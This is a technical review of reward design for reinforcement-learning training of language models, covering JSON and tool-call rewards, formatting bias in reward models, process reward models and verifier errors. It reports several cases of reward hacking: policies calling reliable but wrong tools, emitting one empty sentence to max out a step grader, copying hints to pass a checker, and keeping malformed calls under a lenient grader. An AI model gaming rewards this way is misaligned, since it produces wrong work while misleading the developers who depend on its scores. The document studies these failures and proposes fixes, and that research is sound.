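Hu and Wu compared their trained policy with Outlines, a constrained-decoding program, running on Qwen3-4B.

| Method | JSON validity | Content score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 92.1% | 84.5% | 90.6 |
| Outlines | 100.0% | 79.5% | 15.2 |

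Outlines fixed the syntax completely but was six times slower. The other policy had also trained on recipe content, so its 5-point lead in content doesn't show that the constraint made the recipes worse. Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on worked examples scored 80.0%, about the same as Outlines. Hu and Wu suggest combining their policy with a light constraint in future work, which might give both valid syntax and the higher content score.

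The sixfold slowdown depends heavily on the software. Geng and colleagues found that Outlines took two to three times as long per token as unconstrained decoding, while a program called Guidance took about half as long as unconstrained decoding, because it fills in tokens the schema already determines without running the model. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding on GSM8K took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting. But Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a slowdown of only 1.05 to 1.27 times on a recent version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a newer method that is nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to train for syntax than the recipe comparison suggests.

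It is less clear how enforcing JSON affects accuracy. Verma first asked models for JSON only in the prompt, then also enforced it. On 200 GSM8K problems, enforcement lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 80.5% to 55.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open models and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding when both used the same prompt and expected output format. They attribute earlier losses mainly to comparisons in which the prompt or format differed.

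Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if the model has already finished its reasoning and the schema permits the right answer, blocking invalid tokens cannot lower that answer's probability. The proof doesn't cover constraints that change the reasoning. For example, a schema that requires an opening brace as the first token stops the model from working through a problem beforehand. This could explain Llama's large loss, although Verma's results don't establish the cause.

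Their scoring also marks a correct answer wrong if the extractor can't read it, so some of the benefit may come from readability, as it did with boxed answers in mathematics. Feng and colleagues measured field accuracy separately from schema validity in six commercial models. In all six, field accuracy was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower with the companies' structured-output settings than with a detailed prompt. The prompt also included advice on matters such as default values, so the constraint may not have caused the whole difference.

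## Function calls: well-formed calls before useful ones

A function call is a short piece of structured text, often JSON, in which a model names a tool and gives the values that the tool needs. Another program then runs the tool. Suppose a user asks for tomorrow's weather in Oslo, and the model can choose between `get_forecast`, which takes a city and a number of days ahead, and `get_time`, which takes only a city. The model writes this call:

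```
{"name": "get_forecast", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "days_ahead": 0}}
```

A program can check such a call in six layers.

| Layer | Question | This call |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does it parse? | Yes |
| Tool | Does the named tool exist? | Yes |
| Argument names | Are they the ones the tool accepts? | Yes |
| Argument values | Do they have the right type and content? | Right types, wrong day |
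| Execution | Does the tool run without an error? | Yes |
| Result | Does it return what the user wanted? | No, it returns today's weather |

The call does well on most layers and is still useless. The layers also depend on one another, because a call to a tool that doesn't exist can't run, and a call that doesn't run can't return the right result.

### Separate credit for names and values

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, designed a reward that scores several of these layers separately. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ToolSample*, write it as

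R = R_format + M(R_name + R_key + R_value)

R_format is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 otherwise. The other three terms compare the output with a reference call, measuring the overlap in tool names, the overlap in argument names and the number of correct argument values. M scales the sum of these three terms so that a completely wrong call gets −3 and a perfect one gets 3.

The Oslo call gets one point for the tool, one for the argument names and one for the city, out of four. M converts this to 1.5, and the format point brings the total to 2.5 out of a maximum of 4. (This calculation gives one point per correct value, which fits the range Feng, Wang and colleagues give, although their printed equation also divides by the number of values.) A well-formed call to `get_time` gets −2, and an unreadable one gets −3. Good form alone therefore adds one point in a range of seven,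 far less than in Hu and Wu's recipe reward.

Qian and colleagues studied the type, scale, granularity and timing of the reward. The paper's slides, *Reward Is All Tool Learning Needs*, describe three coarser versions of the reward. One gave no partial credit for tool names, another merged argument names with values, and the coarsest required an exact match for the whole set of calls. Models trained better with finer scoring than with coarse scoring, which could slow progress and lower final performance. Qian and colleagues report a 17% improvement over the untrained models and 15% over models fine-tuned on worked examples.

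Feng, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and found that the scores for tool names and argument names usually improved together, while argument values were much harder to get right. By the middle of training, many prompts produced rollouts with almost identical rewards, which left little difference in reward for GRPO to use.

They therefore changed the weights during training. At first, format is worth up to 2.5 points and content up to 1.5. Later, the format reward ranges from −1 to 0.5, content is worth up to 3.5, and the emphasis moves from names to values. The rewards in recent batches determine when each stage starts. Together with a method for skipping uninformative examples, this schedule raised the score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test, by 3.29 points over ToolRL's 56.96%. This result doesn't isolate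 the effect of the schedule.

### Less reward for valid JSON

Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, also changed the reward weights after seeing what their models learned. They trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with GRPO and LoRA for 500 steps. The models quickly learned to write valid JSON, so the researchers cut its reward from 0.5 to 0.125. They assigned 0.375 to tool names and 0.5 to arguments, which were slightly harder to learn. Any text outside the JSON reduced the whole reward to zero.

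Under this reward, the Oslo call gets 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.75, since one of its two arguments is right.

If a model writes more calls than the reference contains, the reward multiplies the name and argument scores by the number of calls in the reference divided by the number written. This removes the benefit of hedging. Suppose the model must choose between two tools that are equally likely to be right. Writing one call earns 1 if it is right and 0.125 if it is wrong, an average of 0.5625. Writing both always earns 0.125 + 0.875/2, which is also 0.5625. Without the penalty, writing both would always earn 1.

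| Model | Valid JSON, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 73% → 100% | 3.4% → 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% → 100% | 6.1% → 71.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.2% → 100% | 1.0% → 22.0% |

Two of the three models ended with perfect syntax, but roughly three-quarters of their outputs were wrong. The researchers stopped training at 500 steps because they had limited computing power, so accuracy might have continued to rise.

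The smaller JSON reward may have contributed little to these gains. Once every rollout in a group contains valid JSON, the JSON reward cancels out of the advantage, whatever its weight. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already wrote valid JSON every time before training, and it improved the most. Paprunia and colleagues don't report a comparison run with the original weight.

They report, without figures, that with softer penalties the models kept adding explanations around the JSON, filled in arbitrary values when uncertain, and made extra calls that still earned a little reward.

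### Rewards from running the tools

Comparing a model's calls with a reference call works poorly when a query has several good solutions. For example, a model can find highly rated Japanese restaurants by filtering by cuisine first or by rating first. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a reference call by checking each sequence of calls against the tools' schemas and then running it.

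| Component | What earns it | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The whole sequence parses | 0 or 1 |
| Tool names | Every named tool exists | 0 or 1 |
| Argument names | Full credit, minus 0.25 per mismatch | 0 to 1 |
| Argument types | Full credit, minus 0.25 per mismatch | 0 to 1 |
| Execution | Every call runs | 0 or 1 |
| Answer | The final output is right | 0 or 5 |

The total is then scaled to between 0 and 1. A sequence that doesn't parse gets no points, and one invalid tool name removes all the points for names and types. The execution point is all or nothing because later calls often need the output of earlier ones.

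The researchers trained Qwen3-8B for 1,000 steps and tested it on DepthBench, their own set of queries. Depth is the length of the longest chain of calls a query needs. It ranges from zero, when no available tool can help, to six. None of the tools in the test queries appeared in training. The table gives accuracy for four versions of the reward, all of which include format and answer.

| Reward | All queries | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
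|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 66.2% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| With execution | 63.6% | 87.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| With schema checks | 71.3% | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| With both | 98.6% | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

The rise from 0% to 90% at six steps rests on very few queries. The published percentages and the test set's total of 766 imply that only ten queries needed six steps, so the full reward raised the number answered correctly from zero to nine. But the improvement at two steps is just as striking and rests on about 95 queries. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried two other versions of the training algorithm with the full reward, and both scored at least 70% at six steps.

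Adding only the execution reward lowered accuracy on one-step queries by 7 points. The researchers inspected rollouts every 100 steps and found that the model had learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools. These tools ran reliably, so the model collected the execution reward while giving wrong answers. In the Oslo example, this would mean calling `get_time` no matter what the user asked. The researchers didn't report how often this happened, but the pattern fits the fall in accuracy.

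The full reward's advantage was much smaller on other tests. The model trained with it scored 68.9% on BFCL, compared with 66.3% for the model trained with only the format and answer rewards and 64.3% for the untrained model.

The comparison with ToolRL's reward needs more caution. In these experiments, the model trained with it scored 0% at five and six steps and only 37.3% on BFCL, far below the untrained model. When no tool suited a BFCL query, it correctly made no call less than 1% of the time. Yet Feng, Wang and colleagues found that the same reward raised a different Qwen model's BFCL score from 47.7% to 57.0%. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the failure to penalties for valid alternative solutions, but these penalties can't easily explain why a model would call a tool when none is suitable.

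### Why partial credit helped

Partial credit produced the safe-tool shortcut, yet adding more of it removed the problem. One reason is that valid calls are a prerequisite for a right answer:

P(right) = P(valid) × P(right, if valid)

Suppose 2% of a policy's sequences are valid and a quarter of those give the right answer. Then 0.5% of rollouts are right, and about 4% of groups of eight contain at least one right answer. If partial credit raises validity to 95% and a quarter of valid sequences still give the right answer, about 89% of groups contain at least one, and GRPO can learn from the answer reward.

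The recipe reward had no such link, since valid JSON doesn't by itself make a recipe more accurate.

Qwen3-8B had a cold start on these queries. Without examples in its prompt, it got 48.5% of one-step queries right and none of the longer ones. At 48.5%, 99% of groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones, so an answer reward alone could teach one-step calls. The same reward could teach almost nothing about two-step calls, because the model got none of those queries right.

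However, the model could complete longer chains without training when the prompt included three worked examples. It got 72.1% of two-step and 50.3% of six-step queries right, and its overall score of 79.6% was higher than that of every model trained on an incomplete reward. Some of what the model learned from the full reward may therefore have been how to write a chain of calls, which the examples also demonstrated.

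Partial credit can fail because of the second factor in the formula. If the policy reaches 95% validity by switching to tools that rarely suit the query, and only 1% of its valid sequences are right, about 7% of groups contain a right answer, barely more than the 4% at the start.

It is less obvious why schema checks prevented this. A call to `get_time` has a real tool name and the right arguments, so it runs and passes every schema check. Under the full reward, it gets 5 of the 10 points, the same as a call to `get_forecast` with the wrong day. Kulkarni and colleagues credit the checks with helping the model distinguish between tools, but the checks don't test whether a valid tool suits the query.

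A more likely explanation is that the schema checks made the other tools safer to use. When a policy often gets a complicated tool's arguments wrong, a simple tool has a large advantage because it almost always runs. The schema checks give more credit for one mistake than for two, so the policy can learn step by step to call the complicated tool correctly. Once both tools run reliably, using the simple one no longer gets more reward, and the answer reward can favour the right tool. The published ablations are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

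The 5 points for the answer also matter. Kulkarni and colleagues report that with lower weights, the model satisfied the other checks without answering correctly, and training stalled. They give no figures, but GRPO's formula shows the direction of the effect. Take a group with one right answer, four valid sequences with wrong answers and three calls to tools that don't exist:

| Rollouts | Advantage, answer worth 1 | Advantage, answer worth 5 |
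|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +1.15 | +2.03 |
| 4 valid but wrong | +0.67 | +0.30 |
| 3 with nonexistent tools | −1.28 | −1.08 |

The larger weight strengthens the push toward the right answer and weakens the push toward valid but wrong ones. It does nothing in a group with no right answer, so it can't replace partial credit during a cold start.

Standard GRPO, one of the other algorithms, shows that an early plateau can be misleading. With the full reward, its average reward stayed between about 0.72 and 0.75 from step 100 to step 350, then rose sharply after step 400 to nearly 0.9.

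### No argument credit for the wrong tool

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different kind of partial credit. If the right call is `get_forecast` with the city set to Oslo, and the model calls `get_time` with the same city, a purely additive reward may give credit for the matching argument, although it is no use to the wrong tool.

Their gated reward gives 0.4 for the right tool name. Only then can a call earn 0.3 for exactly the right set of argument names, and only after that 0.3 for having every value right. A small separate term rewards or penalizes the output's tags. Leaving that term out, here is how the different designs score two bad calls:

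| Reward | `get_forecast`, wrong day | `get_time`, Oslo | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 2.5 | −2 | 4 |
| Paprunia and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The three designs that use a reference call score `get_forecast` as closer to what the user needs. TIER's reward accepts any route to the right answer, so it can't make that distinction.

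Liu, Yin and colleagues compared their reward with ToolRL's and with a pass-or-fail reward from *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, given only when both the format and the call are right. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 examples, either using all of them in every pass or selecting those near the model's current ability plus some harder ones. They tested the model on BFCL and API-Bank, another test of tool use.

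| Reward | API-Bank, all examples | API-Bank, selected | BFCL, all examples | BFCL, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| ToolRL | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The gated reward scored highest in every column. When the model trained on all the examples, the gated reward led ToolRL's reward by about 2 points on each test. On API-Bank, that is 14 of 597 questions, few enough that chance could have affected the result. Training only on selected examples widened the API-Bank lead to 6.9 points.

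It is unclear whether the gate caused the difference. According to Feng, Wang and colleagues, ToolRL's reward also gives credit for argument names only if the tool name is right. If so, it already has the most important gate, and the two rewards differ mainly in how they score arguments. ToolRL's reward gives credit for each correct argument, while the gated reward requires a complete match. The gain would then have come from making part of the reward coarser, which would be surprising given Qian and colleagues' finding that finer scoring trained better.

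Scoring several layers of a call still seems to help. With selected examples, rewarding only the tool name gave 64.2% on API-Bank, adding argument names raised this to 69.5%, and adding their values raised it to 72.2%. The exact weights mattered less, as seven ways of dividing the reward among the three layers gave scores between 69.3% and 72.5%.

The gated reward neither credits nor penalizes extra calls, which leaves a shortcut open: a model that is unsure which of two tools to use can call both and still earn full marks. Paprunia and colleagues saw this kind of hedging before they added their penalty. There is no clear sign of it in the BFCL results here, as the gated model correctly made no call in 80.4% of cases where no tool suited the query, compared with 76.0% for the ToolRL model.

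### A grader that overlooked malformed calls

All of these rewards depend on a program detecting that a call is malformed. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a run whose grader gave such errors too little weight. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, which is larger than most of the models discussed so far, on a mix of coding, terminal and office tasks. The office tasks used email, calendar and document tools, and a language model provided part of the score. Any task score of at least 0.70 received the full reward of 1.

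At step 93, one rollout earned the full reward even though the parser had rejected 90 of its calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office rollouts used for training contained rejected calls, and rejections affected 94.3% of turns. The reward then collapsed because the model could hardly use its tools. Unlike a model that calls safe tools, this one gained nothing obvious from its errors. They persisted because the grader gave high rewards to rollouts that contained them, and GRPO-like training reinforces each rollout as a whole.

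The team restarted from earlier checkpoints three times, adding a repair each time:

| Restarted from | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | A penalty of 0.1 per format error, with a minimum reward of zero | Performance declined again by step 146 |
| Step 130 | Half the token budget, and at most 50 turns instead of 150 | The reward collapsed at step 187 |
| Step 170 | Zero reward and an immediate end to the rollout at the first malformed call | Training stayed stable through step 270 |

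The first penalty may not have been enough because it is small for a single error and stops increasing at ten. A successful rollout with one malformed call still earns 0.9, while rollouts with 10 and 90 errors both earn zero. Once every rollout in a group has at least ten errors, the rewards are all equal and training has no signal to restore valid calls. The final rule heavily penalizes even a single error while most calls are still valid. But it would also give no signal if every rollout in a group contained an error, so restarting from a checkpoint that made more valid calls was probably essential.

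The evidence for the last repair is encouraging but limited. With the earlier repairs still in place, it kept training stable for 100 steps, compared with 76 for the first repair. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also changed the grader so that a completed task earned credit only if there was evidence for it in actual tool outputs.

Strict error handling didn't prevent every collapse. In the next stage of training, a malformed call still ended the rollout, but the penalty was only 0.1. When the team updated the model on one type of task at a time, the reward for office tasks fell to zero by step 25 and tool use failed again. When every update included all four types of task, training remained stable. The researchers suggest that updates on the other tasks had changed how the model used tools, so a lenient grader was probably not the only cause of malformed calls.

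## Graders that can be satisfied by style

In most of the earlier cases, a designer chose to reward some aspect of form. A model used as a grader can reward form without anyone intending it. The lenient grader in MACO-RL did not penalize malformed calls, but other graders have the opposite flaw and give extra credit for bold text, lists or fluent phrasing, even when the content is no better.

### How a grader learns from preferences

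No program can check whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers often train a reward model to score such outputs. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have people, or another language model, choose the better one. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). Under the usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability

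P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Preference data show which response was preferred, but not why. If winning responses use bold text more often than losing ones, bold text helps predict the winner, and the reward model can learn to give points for it.

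*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of imbalance in several datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, 7.6% of preferred responses contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of rejected ones. When GPT-4 made the choices for the AlpacaEval test, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%.

Better models may also use more formatting, so these percentages alone don't prove bias. For each format, the researchers therefore took 200 responses containing it, removed only the formatting, and had graders compare the two versions. The table gives the share of comparisons that the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

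| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 71–76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% |
| FsfairX 8B | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |

The paper gives two different figures for GPT-4's preference for lists. The graders it tested date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Biases also varied among the tested graders. FsfairX gave lower scores to responses with emojis, and in its training data emojis were slightly more common in rejected responses.

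Even a tiny bonus for bold text can produce a win rate near 100% if the grader applies it every time, because the two versions are otherwise identical. It matters more whether formatting can outweigh content. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked response B above response A, then ranked A above B once A had extra formatting. In one, both responses solved a trigonometry problem correctly, so the formatting only outweighed B's slightly more rigorous explanation.

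### A few hundred biased pairs

To see how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed pairs containing bold text or lists from a set of about 72,000 preference pairs. They then added pairs in which the two responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was labelled as better, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model on each mixture.

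| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The last row represents at most about 500 pairs. That may be enough because the responses in each pair differ only in formatting, and the filtered data contain no counterexamples. Ordinary preference data would contain some, so this is a severe test.

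The researchers next used the biased reward models to select outputs and train models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, with no further training. With a reward model biased toward both bold text and lists, increasing n from 1 to 256 raised the share of selected responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The effect is modest because best-of-n can only choose among responses the model already writes.

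Training can change what the model writes. The researchers used the same reward model with PPO and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse responses. In one-round DPO, the starting model wrote all the responses. In three-round DPO, the updated policy wrote new responses each round, but the total number of prompts was the same.

| Training | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K |
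|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

At first, only 0.4% of responses contained bold text. The reward model compared five responses per prompt, so only about 2% of prompts would have had at least one response with bold text. After a round of training, more responses contained it, so there were more chances to reward it in the next round.

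The policies didn't become generally worse. Mathematics scores changed little, apart from a 3-point loss on GSM8K with PPO, and the AlpacaEval win rate tripled under three-round DPO. But AlpacaEval responses are judged by GPT-4, which has the same bias toward bold text and lists. The test adjusts for length but not for these formats, so some of the improvement may come from formatting.

The added bias wasn't extreme by ordinary standards. Another group trained a model by iterative DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model with no deliberately biased pairs in its training data. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses.

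Simply deleting formatted examples is a costly remedy. It removed 57% of the preference pairs, and the resulting reward model judged responses less accurately. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. The preference loss uses their sum. An extra term discourages the quality score from correlating with the number of bold words or list items and encourages the format score to do so. Developers can then discard the format score. (The paper's text says to keep it, presumably by mistake.)

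Correcting the reward model lowered the win rate from 89.0% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53.0% for lists, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. However, the researchers didn't train a policy with the corrected reward model, so a policy might still learn to use some other format that the reward model overrates.

### A bonus for the wrong kind of text

A grader can also reward a whole type of document. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this problem to the preference loss. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant C(x) to every response to prompt x without changing the loss:

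r(x, y) = r′(x, y) + C(x)

Such a constant does no harm in GRPO, which also compares responses to the same prompt. But a reward model reads the prompt and response together. If, in its training data, every response to a request for a tech article is a tech article, the model may add the constant based on the response's style instead of the request. A tech article written for a different request can then receive the constant as a bonus. It outscores a response in the requested format whenever its extra bonus outweighs its lower quality.

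In one example, the prompt was a request for a simple advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a response written as a tech article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. These scores give the tech article a 53% chance of being better under the Bradley–Terry formula. After the researchers' correction, the article scored −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19, which gives the advertisement an 83% chance.

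The correction, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second output that predicts the average score of responses to a prompt from the prompt alone. During training, an extra loss term penalizes the squared distance between each response's score and this average. Before reinforcement learning, the developers subtract the predicted average from the reward.

The subtraction takes the same number from the score of every response to a prompt, so it can't have changed the ranking in the example. The reward model must have learned different scores under the extra loss term. Subtracting the same number from every score would also have no effect on GRPO's advantages, although it could matter for PPO, which Wang and colleagues used.

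The correction had mixed results. With PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised a reading-comprehension score from 29.5% to 31.6% but lowered the average on MT-Bench, a conversation test, from 3.09 to 2.98 out of 10. It also reduced the reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons from 89.7% to 74.0%. Combining it with a correction for length raised the MT-Bench average to 3.67 and kept chat accuracy at 88.2%. None of these tests measured whether the trained policy wrote in the requested format, so the evidence for the correction comes mainly from the reward scores.

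### Grading each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, given the problem and the steps before it. Developers hope this gives a policy more to learn from than a single score for the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such graders remain reliable when a policy is trained on their scores. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME 2024 problems, with a process reward model as the only reward.

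One of the graders, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers used its lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The sentence contains no mistake, and under this rule each additional step can lower the reward but never raise it, so the wrong output maximizes the reward.

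Earlier tests had partly revealed this grader's weakness. When the researchers deleted the question, its score for a solution fell by only 0.07 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the score depended little on whether the steps answered the question. Yet the grader resisted another attack, in which the researchers searched for 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The tokens they found lowered its average score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. The same search raised the score of a smaller grader, Skywork-1.5B, from 0.305 to 0.924. A grader can therefore resist this kind of attack and still fail as soon as a policy trains on it.

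Skywork-1.5B, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, failed in a different way. The reward was its score at the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the 30 AIME problems. The policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The policy's accuracy had little room to fall, and no comparison run used a correctness reward, so a better grader might also have taught it little on such hard problems.

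### Does rephrasing separate style from content?

Tiwari and colleagues then tried to measure how much of the Skywork reward came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it hadn't trained on, while trying to keep the mathematics the same. If the policy had gained reward through better reasoning, the rewording should not have changed the reward.

| Solutions | Average reward |
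|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, reworded | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, original wording | 0.641 |

The total gain was 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of it, or 43%, which the researchers call the style component. They call the remaining 0.226 the content component.

The loss of reward is good evidence that wording mattered, but the split is less precise than it looks. The researchers report no scores for reworded solutions from the untrained policy, so some of the loss may come from rewording itself. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork grader by an average of 0.02. If the smaller grader reacted the same way, the style component would be 0.149, or 38% of the gain. The loss could also be larger for text that a policy has tuned to a particular grader, because almost any change to that text might lower its score.

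The "content" label is more doubtful. Rewording preserves the number of steps, the equations and the look of a thorough solution, all of which can earn reward even when the mathematics is wrong. Much of the 0.226 may come from these features, because accuracy on the training problems is close to zero. The test only separates reward that depends on exact wording from reward that remains after rewording, so the share gained by exploiting the grader could be higher than 43%.

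### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

These failures have a common arithmetic, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, set out for a grader that either accepts or rejects each answer. They assume that it accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

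correctness = p(1 − q)

Training on the grader's reward raises p, but correctness can still fall if q rises fast enough. Writing p′ and q′ for their rates of change, correctness falls exactly when

p·q′ > (1 − q)·p′

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained from higher acceptance. Suppose 60% of answers are accepted (p) and 30% of those are wrong (q), so 42% of answers are correct. If p rises to 70%, correctness rises to 45.5% if q rises to 35%, but falls to 35% if q rises to 50%.

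This condition follows directly from the definition of correctness. It is harder to say when q will rise. Moya and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, it rises when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

G stands for correct answers, H for accepted errors and N for rejected answers. Each s is the direction of parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of that group. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. The second term is never negative, and it grows as accepted errors become more common if the directions stay the same.

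In the simplest case, a policy chooses among several answers, one of each type, and has a separate parameter for each. Whichever of the two accepted answers is already more common then becomes even more common relative to the other, as happens with answer formats that earn equal rewards.

The researchers tested this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing each of six digits with a pair, so the answer had 12 digits. The grader was a program that checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint.

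Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on worked examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. The last stage of this training used them in proportions of either 30/30/40 or 40/40/20. From each starting point, the researchers ran GRPO five times for 20 rounds, without a KL penalty. These are the average results on test prompts:

| Starting mixture | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
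|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 40/40/20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

The worked examples had taught the model to copy hints, so the experiment shows only that GRPO strengthened a shortcut the model had already learned. Both mixtures also contained equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, and in both cases the policy started out copying more often than it answered correctly. The comparison therefore can't show whether a policy that started out answering mostly correctly would have continued to do so.

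Simulations with much simpler policies suggest it might. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

### Using audits to correct the reward

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't reliably identify accepted errors from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the grader's decisions, and it would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. A developer with no other information can't reduce the number of accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

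Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers with a more reliable check. The training program uses the audits to estimate which parameter change would make accepted errors more common, removes any part of that change that would affect the acceptance rate, and moves the policy in the opposite direction. Every accepted answer is either correct or an accepted error, so a correction that reduces accepted errors without changing the acceptance rate must increase correct accepted answers by the same amount. The researchers use the term "selective control" for reducing accepted errors without reducing correct answers.

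Starting from the 30/30/40 mixture, this method reached 97.2% correctness when the researchers audited every accepted answer. When they audited a random quarter of those answers, it reached 95.2%, using about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

A simpler version, which doesn't protect the acceptance rate, did as well in the end, reaching 98.4% correctness with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. The more complicated version improved faster at first, reaching 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one. At one correction strength, the simpler version is equivalent to training on correctness itself, because subtracting accepted errors from accepted answers leaves only the correct ones. Most of the final improvement therefore seems to come from the audit labels.

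Those labels were exact and easy to produce here because a program could compute the right digits. Auditing a letter or a long proof might require an expert, and style could also sway the auditor. The starting policy also answered about 30% of the prompts correctly, so there were plenty of correct answers for the audits to reward.

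## Reward designs that remove the shortcut, compared

Moya and colleagues needed audits because they couldn't tell from the grader's record which accepted answers were wrong. With a format reward, the designer already knows which component is the shortcut and can change how it counts toward the total reward, delay it, or leave it out.

Here are eight answers to 17 × 6 in which format and correctness are unrelated. Four are tidy and four are untidy, and only one of each kind is right. The table gives each answer's advantage under several rewards. In the last column, wrong answers in the same formats replace the two right ones.

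| Reward | Tidy, right | Untidy, right | Tidy, wrong | Untidy, wrong | Tidy, if all eight are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | +1.89 | +0.38 | +0.38 | −1.13 | +1.00 |
| Format weight 0.1 | +1.84 | +1.61 | −0.46 | −0.69 | +1.00 |
| Gate | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| No format reward, strict extractor | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Each component normalized separately | +1.93 | +0.52 | +0.30 | −1.12 | +1.00 |

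The first row is the design *DeepSeek-R1* used. Every row except the fourth assumes a lenient extractor, and the last row treats the eight answers as the whole training batch.

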